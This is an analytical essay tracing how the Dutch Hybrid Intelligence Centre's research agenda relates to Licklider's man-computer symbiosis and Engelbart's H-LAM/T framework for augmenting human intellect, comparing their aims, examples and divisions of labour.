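# The intellectual roots of the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre: Engelbart, Licklider and human augmentation

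## What is the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, and how is it tied to Engelbart?

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that works with people instead of replacing them. It is led by Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. The programme's subtitle, "augmenting human intellect", matches the title of a report that the American engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote in 1962. One of its founders also describes its aim as a "symbiosis" of human and artificial intelligence. The psychologist and computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider used the same word in 1960 for a partnership between people and computers. Both men wanted computers to help people think, at a time when the founders of AI hoped to build machines that would think for themselves. Despite the matching words, it is hard to establish whether the Centre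 took its idea from Engelbart and Licklider or only some of its vocabulary.

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre's money comes from Gravitation, a Dutch government scheme for long-term research by groups of leading scientists. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) selects the winners. On 30 August 2019 the University of Groningen (2019) announced that a proposal called "Hybrid Intelligence (HI): augmenting human intellect" had won 19.0 million euros and was one of six winners sharing more than 100 million. A second university notice from the same day, *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019), put the sum at nearly 20 million, and van Harmelen and others now usually give it as 20 million.

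Van Harmelen was the main applicant, and the co-applicants included Catholijn Jonker of TU Delft. Six universities founded the programme: the VU, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. It runs from 2019 to 2029, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021. Van Harmelen's later slides, *Hybrid Intelligence*, from about halfway through the term, list seven universities, 50 faculty and some 50 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in two cohorts, with 25 more researchers to come.

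VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?* lists projects at the Centre such as lifestyle advice for people with diabetes, developed with their doctors and nurses, and a camera for microsurgeons in Rotterdam that is meant to understand medical language.

*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, which Akata, Balliet and 24 colleagues published in the magazine *IEEE Computer* in August 2020, is the founding statement. It defines hybrid intelligence as combining human and machine abilities, with the aim of "augmenting human intellect" rather than replacing it, to reach goals that neither could reach alone. The last condition is demanding, because much software makes people faster or more accurate without letting them reach new goals.

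Four research lines follow from the definition, and their initials form the Centre's acronym, CARE. Collaborative research is about building artificial agents that work in synergy with people and take account of each side's strengths and weaknesses. Adaptive research deals with changes in team members, tasks and surroundings while the system is running. Responsible research is about making ethical and legal concerns part of a system's design and operation. Explainable research is about enabling people and agents to explain to each other what is happening, what their goals are and how they plan to reach them.

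The whole programme is based on the distinction between augmenting people and replacing them. Suppose a driver asks a navigation app for a way into town that avoids the motorway. The app searches more map and traffic data than anyone could read and offers a few routes. The driver picks one, departs from it when a street looks blocked, and does the driving. This is augmentation, because the person still takes part in the task and does it better. A driverless taxi that carries the same person across town is replacement, because a machine now does what a driver did. The navigation app example comes from *Cognitive collaboration* (Guszcza, Lewis and Evans-Greenwood, 2017), an essay for the consultancy Deloitte. Whether a tool augments or replaces someone depends on whose task one considers, since the app that augments the driver also replaces the passenger who used to read the road atlas.

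### The trail of the phrase

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), written at the Stanford Research Institute for the US Air Force's research office, set out a framework for raising people's ability to deal with complex problems. The Centre has used the phrase "augmenting human intellect" from the start. It appeared in the title of the 2019 award, in the subtitle of the 2020 research agenda by Akata and colleagues, and on a title slide in van Harmelen's 2020 slide presentation, *Hybrid Intelligence*. The conference series that the Centre started in Amsterdam used the phrase for its first proceedings in 2022 and again for *HHAI 2023* (2023), the proceedings of the Munich meeting. RC Trust's *Mark it in your calendar* (2024) advertised an August 2024 talk by Jonker called "Hybrid Intelligence: augmenting human intellect".

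The agenda's overlap with Engelbart's wording seems unlikely to be pure coincidence. Akata and colleagues almost always write "intelligence", as AI researchers normally do. They use "intellect" only as the object of "augment", which suggests they are using a set phrase.

The phrase may not be a deliberate reference to Engelbart, though. His title has circulated for sixty years, and a researcher can pick it up without having read the report. The Centre's members have also varied the wording. VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* defines hybrid intelligence as "expanding human intellect instead of replacing it", and Van Harmelen also used "expanding" in *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence*, a 2020 essay for Amsterdam Data Science. Writers who meant to quote Engelbart would probably have kept his verb, "augmenting".

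The agenda's reference list has 22 entries, and neither Engelbart nor Licklider is among them. The list contains almost no history of any kind, and its oldest entry dates from 2001. Akata and colleagues mention that researchers were discussing how expert systems should explain their decisions as early as the 1970s, but they cite nothing from that decade to support this. The omission of Engelbart and Licklider therefore doesn't show that the two men had no influence, only that Akata and colleagues felt no need to cite them as influences.

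It also shows whom they were reading on AI replacing people. The first entry is Kambhampati (2019), *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, the written version of Subbarao Kambhampati's address as president of the main American AI association. Kambhampati opens the abstract by claiming that AI has swung between augmenting people and replacing them since it began, and goes on to write that "there is a greater need for AI systems to work synergistically with humans". The agenda has almost the same sentence, with "that work" in place of "to work" and an added clause about systems that simply replace people. Kambhampati does not mention Engelbart or Licklider, but does name a much later forerunner, Barbara Grosz, who gave her own presidential address on collaborative systems in 1994.

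The second entry, another Deloitte essay, has a closer link to the 1960s. In *Smarter together*, Guszcza (2018) argues that today's AI programs are better seen as "cognitive prostheses that can help humans think better" than as thinking machines. Akata and colleagues adopted the sentence, changing the ending to "think and act better", and van Harmelen quoted it in the 2020 slides with the credit "Deloitte, 2018". Guszcza's endnote to the sentence cites the 2017 essay with the navigation app. In that essay, Guszcza and colleagues devote a section to Licklider's symbiosis and recommend it as the most productive way to think about AI. Near the end, they mention Engelbart and give the title of his 1962 report.

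A chain of citations links the Centre's founding statement to Engelbart through two essays from a consultancy. Both essays came out before the 2019 award, so one of them could have supplied the phrase, but nothing shows that it did. For that to happen, someone on the Dutch side would have had to follow an endnote, and a citation of the 2018 essay is not evidence that anyone did.

### Jonker's symbiosis

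The connection to Licklider starts with the word "symbiosis". When the award became public, Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* reprinted a comment Jonker had made for TU Delft's website, in which she said the project was working on "a symbiosis between artificial and human intelligence that strengthens our human intelligence". She compared this to the way a sheepdog strengthens a shepherd's capacity to herd sheep. Jonker has continued to use both images. Leiden-Delft-Erasmus published an interview with her titled *Hybrid intelligence and the computer as a sheepdog for humans*. In *Self-Reflective Hybrid Intelligence*, the slides for a conference keynote, Jonker (2022) put "Symbiosis: Partners" near the beginning and later called the relation "mutualistic", the biologists' term for a symbiosis that benefits both species.

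The sheepdog in Jonker's comparison sees the flock for itself, runs faster than the shepherd and acts on its own judgement within a purpose that the shepherd sets, so it is not a tool like a crook. That makes the Centre's best-known image closer to Licklider's picture of two unlike partners than to Engelbart's, in which the person, the tools and the training form one system. The Centre's public language nevertheless takes its title from Engelbart.

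One document suggests that Jonker may have had Licklider in mind. A biographical portrait of Jonker for the exhibition Alice & Eve lists Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" among its sources, next to Jonker's 2008 inaugural lecture at Delft, on people and machines negotiating together. The portrait's writers consulted most of those sources in September 2019, within weeks of the award. But they compiled the list themselves. They may have heard about Licklider from Jonker, or they may have read "symbiosis" and looked up where it came from. The word is also common enough that Jonker could have used it without a source, so it is weaker evidence than Engelbart's three-word title.

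### Influences that members did name

In the essays, talks and interviews on record, no member of the Centre credits Engelbart or Licklider. Van Harmelen mentions neither in the 2020 essay or in either set of slides. The agenda and the 2020 slides include a short history of tools, in which Engelbart's field is one of five inventions: fire, the wheel, the printing press, the computer and the Internet. Jonker and van Harmelen now co-host Hybrid Society, a podcast described as covering the "uneasy co-evolution" of people and AI. The description mentions no predecessors.

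An acknowledgement would most likely appear in the grant proposal. A public version exists, according to the *Hybrid Intelligence* project page of Cultural AI, a related Dutch research group. The passage Leiden University quoted from the proposal in 2019 promises systems that "augment and amplify rather than replace human intelligence", such as virtual agents that help scientists analyse the literature and form hypotheses, but it contains no history. Unless the rest of the proposal does, the link between the Centre and the 1960s rests on shared wording and similar ideas rather than documented influence.

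The Centre's members have been more willing to discuss contemporary influences. Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden who co-wrote the agenda, said in 2019 that the project "has been strongly informed" by the emerging European focus on human-centred AI. He also tied it to CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that he had helped to start. This is the founders' clearest statement of where the programme came from, and it points to European research policy in the late 2010s. However, Hoos was promoting CLAIRE at the time and had a reason to see its influence on a large new grant.

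In Ammodo's September 2023 interview *Frank van Harmelen*, van Harmelen described the centre's origins as an example of how good ideas often develop in several places at once, pointing to "Human Centric AI" in Germany and Stanford's centre for human-centred AI. By his account, the Dutch were pioneers in 2020 because of the scale of the work and the number of disciplines involved. He has also used chess in talks to explain the basic idea. In the version given in the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Why don't humans and machines get along?*, people were sad when machines began to beat them, but then teams of people and machines began to beat the machines. Guszcza tells the same story at length in the essay that the agenda cites.

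More recent work from the Centre treats 2020 as the beginning of hybrid intelligence. In *Hybrid Intelligence for Digital Humanities*, VU researchers de Boer and Stork (2024) call it a "recently introduced research paradigm" and cite the agenda for it. That is a fair description of the name and the Dutch programme's four research lines, but the idea of machines that extend human thinking is about six decades older.

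The Centre's founders borrowed the title but left out Licklider and Engelbart. Other people in the field do look further back. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, takes the two men's papers as its foundations and presents Engelbart's as an independent and arguably competing vision. Guszcza and colleagues, by contrast, had called Engelbart one of Licklider's disciples.

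## What did Licklider and Engelbart propose?

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed that people think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose abilities complement their own. This way of using computers did not yet exist. A user normally worked out a problem in full, took it to a programmer and waited. Licklider illustrated the drawback with a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, but by then the battle is over, and the twenty feet of numbers it prints only suggest a tactic worth exploring. Engelbart, who finished his report about two and a half years later, also wanted minute-by-minute contact with a computer, but as one part of a larger plan to redesign how people do intellectual work.

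### Licklider's working day

Licklider's proposal assumed that the things computers do well would help people to think, and he accepted that this might need justifying. He looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific work and found none, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log his own working hours. He soon found that the main thing he did was keep records, and he gave up on the level of detail he had planned.

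Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, to decide or to learn something he needed to know. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the relationship at once when the graph was finished. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the data before he could read off the answer in a few seconds.

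Licklider studied only himself, so his figure can't be applied to scientists in general, and he didn't claim that it could. He hoped that his pattern of work was not typical but feared that it was. Even for him the 85 per cent is rough, because he cut the log short and decided on his own what counted as thinking and what as preparation. The study does show that a productive researcher could spend most of his time on work that a machine might do. That is nearly enough for his argument, which would be almost as strong if the figure were 50 per cent.

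Licklider also noticed that he chose what to attempt, "to an embarrassingly great extent", by whether the clerical work was feasible. This finding doesn't depend on the percentage. If other researchers did the same, a machine that plotted and calculated would save them hours and let them take up questions they had been avoiding.

### Two aims and a division of labour

Licklider's first aim was to have computers help people formulate problems. A programmer in 1960 had to foresee every alternative, and the program stopped if an unforeseen one came up. Licklider granted that people who can think a problem through in advance don't need symbiosis with a computer. But he thought they would solve many problems faster by trial and error, with the computer turning up flaws in their reasoning. He also thought they could not formulate some problems at all without its help. His second aim was to let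 people and computers think together in "real time", fast enough to be useful to a battle commander.

Licklider divided the work between people and computers according to what each was good at. People are slow and imprecise, but they do many things in parallel and can change their approach when they learn something new. Computers are fast and accurate but do only one or a few elementary operations at a time, following their programs. So people would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses and judge the results. They would also deal with very unlikely events, which Licklider considered too numerous to neglect. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model and test it against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the other routine work between decisions.

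Licklider gave the computer a share of the judging, although his proposal is often summarized as people judging and machines calculating. The computer would evaluate proposed courses of action wherever there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. It would also do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as it usefully could, in a secondary role. People would set the goals, he wrote, "at least in the early years". He also expected the human and computer contributions to blend in many tasks until they were hard to separate, as when a person and a computer both recall relevant precedents and arrive at the same course of action.

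Much of Licklider's paper is about the obstacles to his proposal. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve one person, so many users would have to share it. Licklider also wanted a desk surface on which person and machine could both draw and write. He suspected that language was the hardest problem, because programmers had to give computers every step, whereas people give each other goals. He saw two possible solutions. Programmers might write software that worked out how to reach a stated goal, though researchers had so far only demonstrated the principle. Or they could supply ready-made routines that a user could call by name and combine while working. Licklider thought the second approach was simpler and likely to arrive sooner, and complained that researchers had neglected it.

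### Extension, automation and the interim

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the tree, and neither species can do without the other. He used a definition that requires two unlike organisms to live in close union, which ruled out the man-machine systems of his day.

In 1954 J.D. North, of the British firm Boulton Paul Aircraft, wrote about "mechanically extended man", a system in which a person supplies the initiative and the direction, and the machine extends an arm or an eye. Licklider saw only one organism there, with equipment to help it. He found the reverse in some large computer-centred control systems, which he suggested calling "humanly extended machines". Their designers had tried to automate everything and had fallen short, so the operators were there "more to help than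 to be helped", doing whatever had proved infeasible to automate.

The distinction means that including a person in a system does not make it a partnership. It is less sharp than it looks, though, because Licklider's list of human duties includes filling in when the computer has no routine for a situation. Operators of a humanly extended machine do this too, but they do not perform the other duties on the list, most importantly setting the goals and judging the machine's contributions.

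Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions people considered their own. Herbert Gelernter's program for the IBM 704 was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and it made similar mistakes. Licklider counted himself an enthusiast for artificial intelligence, and he preferred to concede the distant future to machines rather than argue with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence".

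Before then, he expected people and computers together to make the main intellectual advances for a fairly long time. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The Air Force group's date proved far too early, while Licklider's range was so wide that almost nothing could refute it. The concession also limits his case, because he recommended partnership on the grounds that each side could do things the other could not, and that reason disappears if one side can do everything.

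### Engelbart's H-LAM/T system

Engelbart spent two years on the study behind his report, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*. He defined "augmenting human intellect" as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as necessary and find solutions. The person might work faster or better, or solve a problem that had seemed insoluble. Engelbart excluded "isolated clever tricks". He had in mind the work of diplomats, executives, scientists, lawyers and designers, on problems that might last twenty minutes or twenty years.

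He began from the observation that nobody in a modern society thinks with a bare brain. Someone from a culture without cars may have the same senses, muscles and mental powers as a city driver and still be unable to drive through traffic. Engelbart called what such a person lacks "augmentation means", and his name for the whole, the H-LAM/T system, lists them:

- H is the human, with his or her inborn abilities to sense, think and move.
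- L is language, which for Engelbart covers the concepts into which a person divides the world as well as the symbols for them. Graphs and Arabic numerals belong here.
- A stands for artifacts, meaning physical objects for comfort, for handling materials or for handling symbols. A pencil is one and so is a computer.
- M is methodology, the procedures and strategies with which a person organises work on a problem.
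- T is the training that makes someone skilled enough in the other three for them to be of use.

Engelbart then broke the system's activity down into processes made of smaller processes. Some take place entirely inside the person, some inside an artifact, and the rest are composites of the two. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning it, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. For a short memo, the writer can do the first three steps mentally and needs tools only for the last two. For a long one, every step becomes composite because the writer plans on paper and goes through several drafts. Someone also has to decide which step comes next. Engelbart called this the executive process, and thought a computer would bring significant gains even if it helped only with this.

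The hierarchy explains why Engelbart expected so much from small improvements. He imagined a typewriter that would retype a line of old text when the writer swept a stylus over it. Besides typing less, a writer who can rearrange a draft easily may also put down thoughts in any order, keep more elaborate files and attempt more complicated arguments. A better tool at the bottom of the hierarchy changes the methods further up, and these create uses for abilities that had gone unused. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes this as a co-evolution of tools and human practices, which Engelbart wanted to speed up deliberately.

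### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart went further and proposed a "Neo-Whorfian hypothesis". The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart added that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads directly affect both their language and their capacity for effective thought. In his account, people first thought in unworded concepts and then learned to use symbols, so that a shepherd could remember the number 27 instead of what each sheep looked like. Later they made marks on sand or paper. The next stage would be computers that store, move and transform the marks.

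Engelbart could not easily test this with better tools, so he used a worse one, a pencil fastened to a brick. He and his colleagues wrote out a passage with it and compared the result with typing and ordinary handwriting. They wrote more slowly and less precisely with the brick. To hurry, they had to make the letters larger, and writing the passage twice tired the hand and arm. Engelbart asked how a civilisation would have developed if its handiest writing tool had been like this. He supposed that its people would have kept records differently, done fewer calculations and written fewer carefully reasoned arguments, and that their concepts and symbols would have developed differently as a result.

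The experiment measured only handwriting. It makes it plausible that people write less when writing is hard work, but the further steps to a different language and different thoughts are conjecture, and Engelbart claimed only intuitive support. Engelbart (1963) left the brick experiment out of the book-chapter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, but kept a thought experiment about a cheap pocket device that could find any dictionary definition in under three seconds.

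### The architect and the clerk

Engelbart illustrated his idea by describing an imaginary architect at work. The architect sits at a display about three feet on a side, with a small keyboard and a pointer. A computer, which Engelbart called the "clerk", controls the display and already holds the survey data for a steep building site below a road.

The architect points to two spots on the hillside, and the side of the screen shows the distance and elevation between them. He enters a reference line, and an excavation gradually takes shape in the slope. He switches to a view from above, studies it, and types a list of things to check later. Then he enters specifications, such as a six-inch floor slab and concrete walls eight feet high, and the clerk redraws the scene with the structure in place. He consults handbooks and catalogues through the clerk, adjusts the design, and moves the building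 about five feet to fit the site better.

Next he tries out interior fixtures in a particular room. He wonders whether glare from the windows could blind a driver, and the clerk computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He traces the future occupants' daily routines to see how the doors swing and where people need light. The clerk then combines the routines to find likely congestion and the heaviest load on the utilities. Finally, he stores the design on tape with the lists and considerations behind it. A builder, a client or another architect can load the tape, explore the design and attach notes.

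The clerk makes each idea so quick to try that the architect tries more of them, but it never proposes a building itself. The architect could have worked out the glare on paper, but he might well have decided it wasn't worth the hours, the kind of choice that had embarrassed Licklider.

Later in the report, Engelbart gives the computer more to do. Joe, a fictional expert user, has a computer clerk that checks his arguments for inconsistency. In one exercise, it takes over the executive role and asks Joe a series of questions until it can name and define a concept for him. Joe also reports that three people at linked workstations are perhaps ten times as effective as three without computers. Engelbart had no measurements to support this fictional figure.

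### Researchers as the first users

Engelbart wanted to begin with computer programmers because a programmer can work alone on a large, realistic problem. Programs have an unambiguous structure, so a computer can do useful things with them, and they can be judged by whether they work. It mattered more to his plan that people researching augmentation would themselves be writing programs all the time, because every improvement they made would then help them make the next one.

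Engelbart recommended that four to six people work on getting better at the programming their own research required, starting with simple tools for composing and changing text and building on them. He had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records, but he now preferred to build quickly and roughly because he expected the first ideas to look outdated as the group progressed. He thought real gains would be obvious without sophisticated measurement, and that if none had appeared after about a year, it would be time for "more science". In a second phase, one group would keep improving the researchers' tools while another adapted the results for other professions.

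One obvious weakness of the plan is that people who build a tool and believe in it are poor judges of how much it helps. Engelbart planned for a few people to assess progress, but they would belong to the same project. Success with programmers would also be weak evidence that the tools would help diplomats, because nobody can test a diplomat's solution by running it like a program.

### Partner or redesigned system?

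Both men wanted a person in charge, a responsive display and a machine that did the routine work involved in thinking. They differed on how much the person would have to change. The obstacles Licklider listed are nearly all technical, such as memory, programming languages and displays. He discussed speech recognition because one can hardly take a general or a company president away from work to learn typing. By contrast, Joe, Engelbart's imagined user, has learned to press chords of keys with either hand, uses hundreds of abbreviations and enters text at 180 words a minute, and a visitor watching him cannot follow what he is doing. Engelbart thought fifteen hours' training might be enough for a useful part of the system, but he always meant the user's concepts, habits and skills to change along with the machine.

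Engelbart's system hardly fits Licklider's definition of symbiosis because it contains only one organism and its equipment. It is closer to North's mechanically extended man. Engelbart expected improvements to continue for as long as any of the contributing sciences advanced, not just for an interim period, and he saw no need to wait for more intelligent computers before starting.

Engelbart's view of where intelligence comes from explains the difference. During the study, people joked that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term from the British cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. He rejected the term at first because he wanted to match existing intelligence better to problems, not make people cleverer. He changed his mind after concluding that intelligence arises from organisation, in brains as in computers, whose most impressive feats break down into layers of simple operations.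 On this view, a well-organised combination of person, language, tools and methods could show more intelligence than the person alone, without raising anyone's native intelligence. In the 1963 chapter, Engelbart accepted Ashby's term only "in a special sense", in which the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole H-LAM/T system.

Engelbart's 1962 report suggests that he learned from Licklider but that his main idea had other sources, although the Deloitte essayists called him Licklider's disciple. Engelbart credited Licklider with "the most general clear case for the modern computer" and with coining "man-computer symbiosis". But he gave far more space to Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 had described a desk that linked microfilmed documents into trails. Engelbart had also been organising his thoughts on edge-notched cards for eight years, since well before Licklider's paper appeared. Licklider's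 later help was more practical. The Computer History Museum names him and his protégé Bob Taylor, both at the US defence research agency ARPA, as allies who could offer Engelbart concrete support, and Engelbart began to build his system partly with Taylor's funding.

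## What did the Centre keep from them, and what did it change?

The Centre kept Licklider and Engelbart's main reason for joining people to computers, which is that each can do things the other cannot. It changed the computer's role. A trained person used Engelbart's computer as a clerk, but in the 2020 agenda the computer is a team member that should understand its colleagues, counter their biases and explain itself.

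### Strengths, problems and systems

Akata and colleagues, like Licklider, list what people and machines each do well, but the lists differ. Licklider left pattern recognition mainly to people, though he warned that it was hazardous to generalise about machines whose abilities were growing almost daily. Akata and colleagues write that machines surpass people in many pattern recognition, reasoning and optimisation tasks. They credit people with general world knowledge, common sense, collaboration and a sense of norms. Language models have since weakened the claim that world knowledge is a human strength.

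Large and urgent problems are another shared theme. Engelbart argued that human problems were becoming more urgent and more global, and that their complexity was growing faster than population or output. Akata and colleagues name pandemics, resource scarcity, climate change and the upkeep of democratic institutions. The examples in both texts are much smaller in scale. Engelbart's architect designs one building, and the agenda's three scenarios concern a child with learning difficulties, a teenager with leukaemia and a single chemical compound.

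The Centre also kept the idea of improving the combination of person and machine. Engelbart thought the likeliest source of intelligence was "synergism", a joint effect greater than the sum of the separate ones, and Akata and colleagues want people and machines to cooperate "synergistically". But the Centre's standard is harder to meet, because its definition requires goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone, whereas Engelbart compared his system with an unaided human. Licklider had hoped the combination would outdo both a person and a machine working alone, but in 1960 no computer could do a scientist's work by itself, so it was easy to do better than the machine.

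### From clerk to team member

Akata and colleagues write of "promoting machines from tools to partners". They think a partner needs a theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else believes, wants and intends. They are also interested in second-order theory of mind, which covers what others believe about oneself. A hospital robot with a first-order theory of mind could work out that a nurse wants to pass it in a corridor, and one with a second-order theory of mind could work out that she expects it to move right. They cite simulations in which second-order reasoning helped software agents both to compete and to cooperate.

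Licklider had compared the computer to a colleague, but he did not propose that it model the user's mind. Engelbart came closer with Joe, a fictional expert whose computer records how he uses it, deduces how he has spent his time and sometimes interrupts him with questions. Joe spends about five minutes of every hour reviewing this information and often changes his plans as a result. He uses the data to improve his own methods, whereas the Centre's agent would use its model of a person to decide its own actions.

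The agenda focuses more on mixed groups of people and machines than on single users. This is partly a change of emphasis, since Licklider discussed a wall display for a team and Engelbart described people at linked workstations editing the same material, but their teams consisted of people. In the agenda's hospital scenario, a robot dog keeps a leukaemia patient company and answers simple questions about diet and the daily schedule. It passes medical questions to staff according to their knowledge and their rapport with the patient, and advises the specialists on the patient's mood. Akata and colleagues concede that methods for coordinating software agents may not work for such teams, partly because people won't always take orders from an agent.

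They also want machines to counter human weaknesses such as short-termism, confirmation bias and favouritism towards one's own group. Engelbart thought a lack of intelligence seldom limited what people achieved, and he looked for the limits in their tools and methods. His clerk and Licklider's computer could both point out an inconsistency, but neither man planned to correct systematic errors of judgement.

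This addition complicates Licklider's division of labour, in which people judge the machine's contributions. Someone with confirmation bias may reject the advice that would correct it. If the machine can overrule that person, it is no longer just an adviser. Akata and colleagues do not want people to be "ruled by machines", and propose a conversation in which the machine challenges people and explains its reasoning. They give no rule for what happens if the person and the machine still disagree.

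Ethics and law play almost no part in the older proposals. Akata and colleagues wrote after scandals over fake news, election manipulation and Facebook messages that led to ethnic violence. They blame these partly on systems whose designers had not considered fairness, accountability or transparency. They want developers to check an agent's behaviour against ethical and legal limits, and ask whether agents could reason about such limits themselves.

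The demand for explanation has a more technical cause. Joe can follow a computer process down to its individual statements and read the designer's reasons in linked notes, because a person wrote every step. A neural network gets its internal settings from data, and nobody has written down reasons for them. A system that keeps learning after its release is even harder to explain. Akata and colleagues therefore want such a system to record its own changes, so that people can trace why it made a particular decision at a particular time.

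### Who has to adapt?

Engelbart wanted to redesign language, methodology and training together with the tools, whereas Akata and colleagues leave nearly all the adapting to the machine.

Engelbart thought it very likely that people could devise a more useful form of language than English, which had changed far less since Shakespeare than the world around it. The agenda's aim is for machines to handle the speech, gestures and facial expressions that people already use. Methodology survives mainly as "design patterns", reusable ways of building a system or arranging an interaction. One study that the agenda cites identified five such patterns for a first meeting between a child and a robot and tried them with 75 children aged 8 to 11. The robot's designers choose among the patterns, and the child doesn't have to learn anything. The agenda has several research questions about how machines should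 learn but none about how to train the people who work with them.

There is a good reason for this. Akata and colleagues observe that mostly experts have used AI tools so far, and they want to reach other people. Nobody can expect a sick teenager to take a course first. Engelbart knew this kind of objection, and he has Joe mention outsiders who insist that a practical system should not require its users to program. Joe replies that this is like saying the owner of a home workshop need not know how to change a drill size.

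By Engelbart's reasoning, though, the Centre's choice limits what its tools can achieve, because he expected the largest gains when people reorganised their work around a new tool. In their paper on AI for the humanities, de Boer and Stork advise toolmakers to adapt to scholars' preferences. They report that humanities scholars tend to prefer close reading of individual sources, avoid systematic keyword searches and distrust sophisticated tools. Software that respects these habits is more likely to find users, but Engelbart would have wanted to redesign the habits too. De Boer and Stork leave some room for new methods, since they also want systems that help scholars move between close reading and the computer analysis of large collections.

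### The scientist and the virtual assistant

In the third of the agenda's scenarios, a scientist at a pharmaceutical company is studying a compound that might inhibit the degeneration of nerve cells. There is far too much data online for one person to read, so the scientist asks the laboratory's virtual assistant for help. The assistant searches dozens of databases and scans the recent literature. It emails researchers who have published relevant papers, leaving out anyone who works for a competitor, and consults the hybrid system of a sister laboratory in China. The scientist and the assistant then analyse the findings and conclude that other researchers have already tested the compound without success. According to Akata and colleagues, this takes a day instead of weeks. They say researchers have tested early versions of all three scenarios, but give no measurements of the time saved.

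Engelbart would describe the same job differently. In his framework, the scientist is the human, the workstation and databases are the artifacts, and the language includes tags that mark a result as, for instance, a failed test or an untried prediction. The methodology is a plan for the search, and training enables the scientist to write and revise it. Joe does something similar when he wants to know whether he can safely reverse two steps in a procedure. He phrases a question, and the computer follows the tagged links in his files and finds, in about three seconds, a process that the change would cripple. For questions the tags do not cover, the computer records where he has looked and guides him through the rest of the search.

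| | The agenda's scenario | The same task as an H-LAM/T system |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches? | The assistant, which also picks the people to contact | The computer, following the scientist's plan |
| Who judges the findings? | The scientist and the assistant together | The scientist, while the computer checks for inconsistencies |
| Who decides? | Both reach the conclusion; the scenario stops before anyone drops the compound | The scientist |

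The assistant differs most from Engelbart's clerk in how it handles the emails. Before sending them, it has to work out who is relevant, who counts as a competitor and how much it may reveal about the company's research. The clerk could apply a list of banned companies, but it would hand back any step that needed a broader view.

The H-LAM/T scientist might gain more in the long run. When Joe gives up on a problem, he leaves an organised record of what he tried and a "sentinel process" that alerts him if something turns up that might help. The agenda's scientist gets a quick answer but may be no better at the next search.

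### Helpers in the loop

Akata and colleagues claim that their kind of collaboration goes beyond human-in-the-loop machine learning. In its basic form, that method has five steps:

1. People label some examples, such as photographs of galaxies.
2. A program fits a model to the labels.
3. The model classifies new examples, and the program picks out those it is least sure of.
4. People label or correct these cases.
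5. The program retrains the model with the new labels, and the cycle begins again.

Choosing the uncertain cases in step 3 is called active learning, and it saves people from labelling examples that would teach the model little.

Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research worked on a more refined use of human labels and called the general approach "hybrid intelligence" four years before the agenda. *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence* (Kamar, 2016) describes CrowdSynth, a system she and colleagues tested on data from Galaxy Zoo, a project whose volunteers classify images of celestial objects. CrowdSynth uses 453 features of each image to estimate how accurate the automatic analysis is likely to be. It also estimates each volunteer's accuracy, and weighs the value of one more human opinion against its cost. It matched the best accuracy of the original project with 47 per cent of the volunteers.

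For Kamar, a hybrid system integrates human intelligence into an AI system to make up for the machine's shortcomings. People are its "helpers", and CrowdSynth succeeds by needing fewer of them, so it is hard to call the system augmentation. Its volunteers resemble the operators of Licklider's "humanly extended machines". Kamar recognised the limitation and ended by calling for a move from helpers to teamwork, as with the driver of a semi-autonomous car, who takes part all the time rather than only when prompted.

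Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) set two conditions in their article *Hybrid Intelligence*. People and machines must together get better results than either could separately, and they must keep improving by learning from each other. The article's example is AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, which first learned from the moves of human experts and later played moves that taught professionals something new. AlphaGo illustrates mutual learning well, but it is a poor example of joint performance because it played against the professionals, not with them.

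The Centre's definition has a similar condition about results. It does not require people to learn, so Dellermann and colleagues are closer to Engelbart on training. It adds that machines should augment people instead of replacing them, and that designers should consider ethical, legal and societal issues. A system could therefore meet both 2019 conditions and still not meet the Centre's. Akata and colleagues cite neither of these earlier definitions.

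Akata and colleagues base their claim to go beyond the loop on reciprocity. In the training cycle, people help the program, but in a reciprocal team the program also helps them. An assistant might ask a chemist to check a doubtful result, and might also warn the chemist, without being asked, about neglected contrary evidence. They draw on research into why people cooperate, including work on returning favours and learning social norms. But they offer no test of whether a system has achieved reciprocity, so for now it is only an aim.

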